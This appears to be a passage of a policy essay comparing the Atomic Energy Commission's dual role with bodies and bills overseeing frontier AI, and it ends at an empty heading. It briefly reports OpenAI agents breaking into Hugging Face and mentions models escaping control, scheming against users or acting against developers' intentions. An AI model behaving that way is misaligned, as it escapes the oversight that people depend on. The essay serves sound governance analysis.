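France had other advantages. A single state utility bought nearly all of its reactors from one manufacturer, in a few standard designs, and the country had little coal or gas of its own. American utilities bought from four manufacturers and often changed the design. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research that found savings in France when the same firm built the same model repeatedly. An agency that promotes reactors could encourage repeat building, but Congress could also have encouraged standard designs while keeping an independent regulator.

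French construction has been slow since the regulator became fully independent in 2006. The Flamanville 3 reactor, begun in 2007, did not supply electricity until December 2024. Devanney could count this in his favour, but before that France had not started a reactor for about sixteen years, and many of the people who knew how to build one had retired. Finland's Olkiluoto 3, which has the same French design, also ran far over time and budget.

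Nuclear construction costs in Japan eventually rose even though the government both promoted and regulated the industry, so Japan's record does not show that a friendly regulator keeps costs down. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the American Enterprise Institute's edition of Pielke's essay, gives construction costs for 58 Japanese reactors in 2010 dollars. They fell through the 1970s to between about $1,300 and $2,400 per kilowatt, then rose to between $2,200 and $5,700 for reactors begun from the 1980s to 2004. Japan still avoided anything like the American increase and built much faster than the United States did.

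In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its power, and three reactor cores melted. In July 2012 a parliamentary inquiry led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, and concluded that the industry had captured its regulator. Both the regulator and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a complete loss of power, but the regulator had not made the company prepare for it.

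The inquiry also compared Japan's regulator with the NRC. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare ways to cool their reactors even if large parts of the plant were lost. Japan's regulator knew of these measures but did not pass them on to the utilities. Kurokawa and his colleagues thought the accident might have been preventable if Tokyo Electric had adopted them. A separate government inquiry under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura also called for the regulator to be independent.

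Japan created an independent regulator in September 2012. By then nearly all of its reactors had shut down, and from September 2013 to August 2015 none was running. Devanney complains that the new agency must ignore the hardship of keeping usable plants closed. The hardship is real, but much of it came from an accident that a tougher regulator might have prevented. The French and Japanese records suggest that a combined agency can help a country build quickly but can also put the whole programme at risk.

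### The return of promotional aims

Since 2024 the United States has moved partway back towards the arrangement it ended in 1975. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement. The agency must still protect the public, but it must also regulate efficiently and in a way that does not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the commissioners adopted a statement that describes the NRC as "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. The Act also reduced the NRC's fees for companies seeking to license advanced reactors.

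The Act does not restore the dual mandate, since it does not require the NRC to fund reactors or find customers for them. A regulator can consider how delays harm the public without wanting every application to succeed. Whether the change alters any safety decision will depend on how commissioners interpret "unnecessarily".

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power, with a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. One required the NRC to decide most applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires. The NRC also had to reconsider the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe threshold, and the rule that plants must keep doses as low as they reasonably can, even when they are already below the legal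 limit.

Trump also tightened his control over the NRC. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, who said the dismissal was illegal and without cause. The NRC still isn't responsible for promoting reactors, but a president who wants more of them now has much more influence over the people who review them.

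Another of the May orders gave some of the work of judging reactors to the Department of Energy, which descends from the half of the AEC that developed and promoted them. The department was to approve at least three test reactors, aiming for each to reach criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. Companies pay for their own projects and need the department's authorisation instead of an NRC licence. In 1974 Congress had required the department's predecessor to get NRC licences for reactors it built to demonstrate a commercial design. The administration holds that the new test reactors are research reactors, which the department may authorise itself.

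Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counted seven new small reactor designs that had reached criticality by 22 November 2026:

| Reactor | Developer | First criticality in 2026 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZiaCore | Los Alamos National Laboratory | April to May | Nevada |
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | 4 June | Idaho |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June | Utah |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June | Idaho |
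| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Idaho |
| Groves-1 | Oklo | 5 August | Texas |
| eVinci (one-fifth scale) | Westinghouse | 24 August | Nevada |

Five of the seven belonged to the department's pilot programmes. Freedom Bunker says the July target was for reactors outside the national laboratories, and on that strict reading the department missed it. Antares ran its reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, and so did Deployable Energy (Patel, 2026, *Deployable Energy's Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL*). Even so, Antares went from selection to a working chain reaction in less than ten months, much faster than sceptics had expected.

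The tests are weak evidence about safety. Mark-0, Ward 250 and Aalo-X ran at practically zero power, so their cores produced very little of the decay heat that can melt fuel after a shutdown. Antares has since dismantled Mark-0 to make room for a successor, which it plans to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027. In late October the department approved the industry's first safety analysis covering full-power operation, for Radiant's Kaleidos reactor. In mid-November officials were still reviewing whether Radiant was ready to start.

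### Supporters and critics

Supporters say the programme restores a stage of development that American companies had been skipping. According to Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, earlier developers often went from small experiments straight to a full-sized commercial plant, where any mistake was extremely expensive. A small test reactor lets developers find mistakes sooner. This is a good argument for building test reactors quickly, but not a reason to give the NRC no say in them. According to Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor*, commercial versions will still need an NRC licence. The tests will also give the NRC data it would otherwise lack.

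Critics object to the department choosing the companies, working to the president's deadline and also judging whether the reactors were safe to start. In a headline, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it "Celebrates Fourth Criticality Ahead of July 4th Goal". Breakthrough Journal supports the programme but concedes that the date was chosen for effect. Lewis Strauss had put himself under similar pressure over the Fermi reactor in 1956. The stakes are lower this time because the reactors are small and most of the tests produced little radioactivity, but officials again had a public target that a cautious safety decision could make them miss.

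Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, blame AI companies for much of the new haste. They cite a forecast that generative AI will increase data centres' power needs by 160 per cent by 2030, and report that AI companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that companies and governments are trying to add nuclear power faster by weakening radiation rules, using language models to write licensing documents, and relying on unproven reactor designs.

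They fear that a less independent NRC will accept more risk to the public in return for benefits that go mainly to AI companies. They also warn of a conflict of interest when those companies invest in the firms that will supply their power. They argue that having a language model draft licensing documents could defeat the purpose, because writing a safety case makes engineers work out why a plant is safe. A reviewer could catch some of the mistakes, but would be working under an 18-month deadline.

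The evidence that AI is behind the change is stronger for the 2025 orders than for the ADVANCE Act. Trump's order on the NRC names artificial intelligence among the industries that nuclear power could supply. The Senate passed the ADVANCE Act 88 to 2, and the act's supporters also wanted low-carbon electricity and a stronger position against Russian and Chinese reactor builders. Complaints that the NRC was too slow also predate the AI boom by decades. But a company that wants power by 2028 gains little from a reactor that opens in the late 2030s, so it has good reason to press for shorter reviews, as utilities short of electricity did in 1971.

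## Which government bodies oversee frontier AI, and which also promote it

No government has given a single body the powers over AI that the AEC had over nuclear technology. In the United States, several departments test frontier models, and companies take part voluntarily. Most of these departments also have orders to help American AI companies stay ahead of foreign rivals. The closest match to the AEC's dual mandate is an office in Brussels that enforces binding rules on AI models and also encourages European companies to build and use them.

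### The Commerce Department's testers

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

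In his 2025 statement, Lutnick directed the centre to sign voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. He also directed it to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and help the United States dominate international AI standards. The centre therefore tests the industry's models while also promoting the industry abroad. It cannot make rules, and a company can refuse to let it test a model.

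One recent test came out of a partnership with Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half right, and the best got about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The test looks useful, but Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. The AEC had a similar conflict of interest in 1966, when it chose six industry employees for its task force on emergency core cooling.

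The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, the Associated Press reported in November 2026 in a story that La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. At the time, it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems performed, which Congress had begun asking about in August.

Its independence is also in doubt. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who helped write the administration's 2025 plan for winning the AI race. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two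 former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen. Harold Price, the AEC's chief regulator, had his commissioners' attention, but they were also responsible for the success of the industry he regulated.

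### The National Security Agency and the voluntary framework

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides which AI models need the closest attention and so count as "covered frontier models". The decision is based on a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, which Trump told several departments to develop in an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

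The White House completed its voluntary AI testing framework on 3 August but did not publish it. It also did not disclose how the government would measure models or when companies would start using the framework (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. She suggests that research centres under contract to the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, because these centres take no money from AI developers.

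This would make the checking independent of the companies but not of the military, which wants to use the models itself. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software is a danger to American networks, but it could also help the NSA break into foreign ones. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA therefore judges a technology that the national security agencies are eager to use, much as the AEC did.

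The Congressional Research Service points out that the framework will miss models if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government can evidently act against a model without a licensing system. The June order creates no procedure like the AEC's, which let a company contest a licensing decision at a public hearing and then in court.

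### The Department of Energy

The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's weapons programme and laboratories, and it still has the widest range of functions of any American agency. In November 2025 Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses the national laboratories' supercomputers and data to train AI models for scientific research. The programme's goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The next month 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed agreements to take part.

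The department also promotes AI by offering companies land. In July 2025 it chose four of its former AEC sites for private data centres and the power plants to supply them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River.

The Department of Energy's testing of AI comes from its work on weapons. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains nuclear warheads, has checked whether Anthropic's models reveal information that could help someone build one. The agency and Anthropic also developed a program that spots suspicious conversations about nuclear technology. Few people outside the weapons laboratories could do the testing, because a tester has to know the secret information to recognise that a model has revealed it.

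The department builds and buys AI systems, funds research, supports the industry and tests some of its products. But it cannot license a private company's model or order the company to withdraw it.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and creates no regulator. By November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

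Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later as a follow-up to the accord, according to Financial Express's *Who is Jay Clayton?* Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, heads the force. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

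The Force's main task is to keep the United States ahead in AI. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*. The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. Cybernews, in *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, reports that its charter also calls for a review of how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents. The Force may recommend only improvements that can be made under existing law.

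The Force is only a committee, but it brings together the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law against technology companies, and the Pentagon, which buys their products. Its stated aim is national leadership. This arrangement is much looser than the AEC's because the FTC keeps its own staff and legal powers, but the FTC's chairman now has a reason to care whether the companies he investigates succeed.

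The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, and prosecutors must notify it, if it asks, before they open an investigation or bring charges. It will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". The task force takes over the work of a group that the attorney general created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. The AEC's supporters similarly kept the states out of reactor regulation, but they did so through a federal law that gave the job to a federal regulator.

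### Brussels and London

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office in January 2024 within the department responsible for digital policy. Under its founding decision, the office is meant both to help enforce the EU's AI Act and to speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI that would make the European economy more competitive. The same department manages spending on AI research and supports "gigafactories", very large computing centres where European companies could train their own models.

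The office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself. The Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the office. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

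This is a dual mandate in the full legal sense, with promotion and regulation even closer together than they were at the AEC after 1961. The effect may differ from the AEC's because most of the companies the office regulates are American, while most of those it wants to help are European. An official who hoped to see a European developer succeed might be lenient with that company and strict with its rivals. The office has had these powers for only a few months, too short a time to judge the effect.

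Britain's AI Security Institute has no such powers. The government set it up in November 2023, and it tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It also funds outside research on AI safety and publishes much of its own research. The Associated Press puts its budget at about $80 million a year.

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose other duties include using AI to make Britain richer. In February 2025 the department announced that it was renaming the institute from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. In the same press release, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models, which the institute tests, in public services. The institute's staff do not negotiate such deals, but the same minister is responsible for the institute and the deals.

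### What each body does

The AEC appears in the first row for comparison.

| Body | Builds or buys AI | Funds research | Promotes the industry | Tests models | Sets binding rules | Investigates incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1954–1975 (nuclear technology) | Both | Yes | Yes | Reviewed reactor designs | Yes | Yes |
| CAISSI (US Commerce Department) | No | Works with research partners | Yes, mainly abroad | Yes, if companies agree | No | No |
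| NSA | Buys | Yes | No | Yes, for cyber capabilities, if companies agree | No | Only as part of cyber defence |
| US Department of Energy | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly for nuclear risks | Not for AI | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | No | Yes | No | No | Reviews how the government learns of them |
| US Justice Department task force | No | No | Through advice on legislation | No | No | Yes, if someone may have broken the law |
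| EU AI Office | No | Yes, with the rest of its department | Yes | Yes, and can compel access | Enforces them | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | No, but its ministry buys AI | Yes | No, but its ministry does | Yes, if companies agree | No | No legal power |

No American body in the table is responsible for finding out why an AI system went wrong when nobody has broken the law. The NRC also had no office for studying mishaps at working plants until after the Three Mile Island accident.

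### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would add mandatory AI testing to the Department of Energy's functions. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. In 2023 they had instead proposed that an independent body license advanced AI.

A bill before Congress would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves). According to *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, in Biometric Update, testers would assess whether a model could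 escape human control, scheme against its users, help a foreign enemy or damage critical infrastructure. The secretary could propose a new threshold, but Congress would have to approve it.

A company that did not take part could not release its model, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The department would also recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress every year. Its options would include nationalisation if artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seemed likely.

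Neither chamber has voted on the bill. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced, and Blumenthal is its only co-sponsor. The Lobby News page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists hearings in the Homeland Security Committee, but other legislative trackers show nothing after the referral. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

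The bill would recreate much of the AEC's conflict of interest without giving the department all of the AEC's power. The department would have to judge models made by its partners in the Genesis Mission, so an official who found a partner's model dangerous would also cast doubt on the department's own flagship programme. The AEC could refuse a licence, but the department could only report its findings, because the bill would require companies to submit to testing without requiring their models to pass.

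That limit might not last. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the scheme regulation in all but name and expects it to turn into active regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new money. The lack of money may be the greater weakness, because the testers would have to compete with the department's other programmes for staff and computers. Something similar happened at the AEC, where Milton Shaw's division cut safety research on water-cooled reactors and spent more on the breeder reactor.

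The best argument for the department is that its laboratories already employ scientists with security clearances and own some of the world's most powerful computers. In 1954 Congress likewise cited a shortage of experts as its reason for leaving reactor safety with the AEC. The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons and much weaker for the bill's other concerns, such as labour markets and civil liberties, where the department has no special knowledge.

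In July 2026, Representatives Celeste Maloy of Utah and Sara Jacobs of California introduced a narrower bill, the ATOMIC Act, under which the department would test AI systems only for nuclear-related risks, such as revealing sensitive information. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the bill would apply to companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, and the programme would run for seven years. The department would handle one hazard it understands well, and other agencies could deal with the others.

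### Proposals for a single regulator

Other members of Congress want a new regulator. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, Representative Ro Khanna of California called for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and airplanes. He also supported "kill switches" to shut down dangerous systems, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The nuclear and aviation regulators both once promoted the industries they oversaw. Congress removed that role from the nuclear regulator in 1974 and mostly removed it from the Federal Aviation Administration in 1996.

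In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the more detailed Frontier Act, which relies on the Commerce Department. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary for AI security would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, with requirements that depend on a company's revenue and resources. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could seek civil or criminal penalties against a company that disobeyed.

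This bill would create a dual mandate more clearly than Hawley and Blumenthal's would. The Commerce Department has had a legal duty since 1903 to foster and promote American commerce and manufacturing. The under secretary would have a separate staff but would report to the same secretary as the officials who help American companies sell abroad. A commerce secretary who suspended a leading AI company would have to explain the lost exports to the president. The bill would repeat the AEC's internal separation of 1961 and add an emergency power.

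The same two representatives had circulated an earlier draft in June, the Great American AI Act. It would have put the Commerce Department's testing centre into law and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its present budget, but the centre would still have written only voluntary standards. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, large developers would have had to report critical safety incidents to the government, and states could have regulated models already in use but not the development of frontier models.

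Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, which makes some of these ideas more likely to reach a vote. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects bipartisan bills on frontier model safety but thinks divided government makes it uncertain that any will become law. Trump, who has dismissed calls for stronger regulation, can veto any bill that passes.

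Some Democrats also want Congress to concentrate its own oversight. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee on AI, and in October Representative Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, declined to rule out a select panel. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee heads lobbied against a panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Their motive may be selfish, but the history of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gives them a reasonable argument, because the AEC's critics had no rival committee to turn to as long as the agency existed.

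### A state-led project

Others have proposed that governments develop frontier AI themselves. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that would outperform the most brilliant people at every task. It asked Congress to fund leading AI companies and allow multi-year contracts with them.

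Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a more elaborate plan, with safety rules and four institutions, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted online in July 2025). All four institutions depend on controlling access to the most advanced AI chips. He argues that this is practical because only five to ten companies can afford frontier training, and many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each item that nuclear exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

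The first institution would be a regulator in each country. Developers would at first notify it of large training runs, and might later need its approval before training a model and again before releasing it. These two approvals would resemble the AEC's construction permit and operating licence. Auditors could send coded questions to random chips in data centres. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, though the method would not reveal what it was computing.

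Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor national regulators. He deliberately gives it a dual mandate to share research and benefits as well as check safeguards. An agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would stop countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. Promotion would have a purpose here that it did not have at the AEC, because access to chips and benefits would persuade countries to accept inspections.

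Finally, the United States and its allies would join with companies to train frontier models at heavily guarded sites. Belfield would start with a pilot project, increase investment gradually, bring in the remaining projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. He thinks this partnership would be safer and more legitimate than projects run by big technology companies or single countries. He concedes that the whole plan becomes much less attractive if AI progress stops depending on enormous amounts of computing power.

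The builder and the regulators would be formally separate, which is better than the AEC. But the United States would both lead the partnership and appoint its regulators. The international agency might be a stronger check, though it would need the cooperation of the same governments. Once the remaining projects joined, the participating countries would have no private frontier developer left to regulate, only their own project, as the United States did with reactors in 1946.

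## How far the nuclear record applies to a single AI agency

Representative Ro Khanna's call for a federal AI agency like the one for nuclear energy invites an obvious objection. The United States has already put one technology under one agency, and Congress abolished that agency after 28 years. Set out in steps, the objection is:

1. The AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.
2. Combining those duties weakened its regulation.
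3. Moving regulation to a separate agency was the right remedy.
4. A single agency for frontier AI would combine the same duties.
5. Congress should therefore not create one.

Nobody disputes that the AEC had both duties, because the 1954 Act gave them to it. The other steps are less secure.

### Whether combined duties weaken a regulator

The AEC's history supports this claim better for decisions about disclosure and research than for decisions about licensing. Officials withheld accident studies and test results to protect the industry, and the division that developed reactors cut research that the regulators needed. There is much less evidence that the AEC licensed reactors it should have refused. Later experiments suggested that the emergency cooling systems it approved would probably have worked.

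One agency's history cannot show whether this pattern is typical, but Carrigan compared many federal agencies. In the 2012 dissertation behind his book, the 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 out of 100 for meeting their goals. The 11 agencies that only regulated averaged 63.3, and the 95 that did not regulate averaged 56.2. The agencies with combined duties scored about 24 per cent below the first of these groups and 15 per cent below the second. (The Cato Institute's review of the book gives 32 and 17 per cent, which appear to be the same gaps measured from the lower score.) After Carrigan controlled for each agency's budget and political leaning, agencies with combined duties still scored about 9.5 points lower.

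Carrigan's figures do not quite fit the usual story about the AEC, in which promotion crowded out safety. The combined agencies scored about the same on their other work and on regulation, 48.2 and 49.0. If promotion generally crowded out safety, they should have scored well on the first and badly on the second. The similar scores look more like a result of confusion about priorities than a sacrifice of one duty to the other. He also argues that combining duties can still be the better choice when the two kinds of work need close coordination. The comparison with pure regulators is shaky because there were only 11 of them, but the evidence leans against combining duties.

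### Whether separation was the right remedy

Separation alone changed less than its supporters had hoped, since the NRC's largest reforms came only after the Three Mile Island accident.

Governments often break up an agency before anyone has established what went wrong, so the popularity of this remedy is poor evidence that it works. The Interior Department announced the breakup of its offshore drilling regulator about a month after the 2010 Gulf oil spill began. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) quotes the interior secretary already blaming the agency's "conflicting missions".

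Separation also protects a regulator less than it did in 1974. Congress gave NRC commissioners fixed terms and allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without such a reason. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. The case concerned only the Federal Trade Commission, so a commissioner dismissed from another agency could still sue, but the majority's reasoning would be hard to confine to one agency.

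A president who wants American AI companies to win can now have authority over both the officials who promote the technology and those who judge its safety, as the AEC's five commissioners did. Separate agencies would still have their own staff, budgets and files, and a president who fired a regulator to get a model released would have to do it in public. Even so, the difference between separate agencies and separate offices within one agency is smaller than it was when Congress broke up the AEC.

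The Court's majority accepted that the president need not be able to dismiss the heads of an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). A body that only investigated AI incidents and published its findings might qualify for this possible exception, while one that issued licences would not. But the exception may be very narrow, because Sotomayor's list also included the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and cannot regulate anyone.

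Justice Neil Gorsuch, who sided with the majority, asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Congress now knows this, and before giving any AI agency the power to stop a company's work, it would have to decide whether it wants a president to control that power.

### Whether a single AI agency would have to promote AI

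An agency can oversee every frontier model without helping anyone build or sell one. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) starts from the NRC and suggests a five-member commission that could investigate companies, require reports from them, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He is undecided whether it should license models and whether AI companies should pay for it. None of the sixteen points in his outline would have the commission build, fund or promote AI. He doubts that Congress can still make such a body independent, and suggests that the president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, though nobody could enforce the promise.

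*When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) also favours "consolidated authority" over AI, with licensing and the ability to intervene quickly. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes that Congress create an expert agency with a wider scope, which would enforce rules on safety testing, encourage competition among technology companies and protect personal data. Such an agency could have conflicting goals even if it did not promote AI, since expensive safety tests might drive small developers out of the market. That conflict is milder than the AEC's, because the agency's officials would not be protecting projects of their own.

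Other proposals, such as the Frontier Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would recreate much of the AEC's conflict of interest. Whether a single agency would repeat the AEC's mistake therefore depends much more on the functions Congress gives it than on its scope.

The NRC is the clearest counterexample to the argument that the AEC's breakup is a reason not to create a single AI agency. When Congress took away the AEC's promotional work in 1974, it left one commission in charge of civilian nuclear hazards, which is close to putting a whole technology under one regulator. The evidence supports a narrower rule, that the people with the final say on a model's safety should not also be responsible for the success of that model or its developer.

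### How AI differs from nuclear technology

Even this narrower rule comes mostly from reactors, and AI differs from them in ways that affect how a regulator would work.

In 1954 private companies could not build reactors without the government's fuel, laboratories and secret information, which was one reason Congress told the AEC to help them. AI companies own their models and employ most of the people who know how to build them. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that critics of the nuclear comparison often point to this difference. The difference weakens the case for a combined agency, because AI developers hardly need a federal body to get them started.

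It also means that an AI regulator would depend more on the industry. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, warn that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. The AEC favoured the industry partly because it had a legal duty to build it up. An AI regulator with no such duty might still favour the industry because only the companies could explain their models to it. Some researchers propose that private auditors check companies' management and security while government staff test the models. This would reserve scarce government experts for the work where independence matters most.

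A reactor stays in one place for decades, and its owner needs permission to make important changes. A developer can change a model's behaviour in days with further training, and anyone who obtains the weights can copy it. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, add that plutonium and enriched uranium leave traces that inspectors can detect, while AI is mostly software. They would prefer something like the Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. That agency regulates food, drugs and medical devices, so their objection applies to copying nuclear inspections, not to having a single broad regulator.

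Advanced chips are easier to track than software, but they give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and controlling them does nothing about a model whose weights are already public. Nobody can recall every copy of a published model the way the NRC can order a faulty reactor to shut down, so an AI regulator has to act before release, and quickly. A review as long as the AEC's in the early 1970s would last through several generations of AI models. The need for speed is a reason to give one body clear authority to decide, because several regulators would have to agree among themselves.

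AI is easier to test than a reactor in one respect, because testers can run a model thousands of times in a day, while the AEC waited more than a decade for a realistic experiment on emergency cooling. But the results are harder to interpret. Judge and colleagues point out that the behaviour of AI systems emerges from training rather than line-by-line design. An inspector therefore cannot check it against a specification as he would a pipe or a valve.

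AI's hazards are also more varied than those of reactors. Nearly all the dangers that worried the AEC's reactor staff involved radioactive material getting out. People can misuse AI models to attack computer networks or design biological weapons, and models can also act against their developers' intentions. Kierans and colleagues compare this last danger to a reactor meltdown rather than a nuclear bomb, because both are accidents with a useful technology. They accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. In 2023 Afina and Lewis wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which shows that models can get out of their developers' control, though not that AI threatens humanity.

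Such different hazards call for different experts, which is an argument for several regulators. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* gives a related warning against a very broad international agency without a specific mandate. But all the hazards can come from the same model, and delaying or changing that model may remedy each of them. In the Calvert Cliffs case, the judges argued for weighing all of a project's effects together, and their argument applies equally to a decision about releasing a model.

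### The research on nuclear analogies

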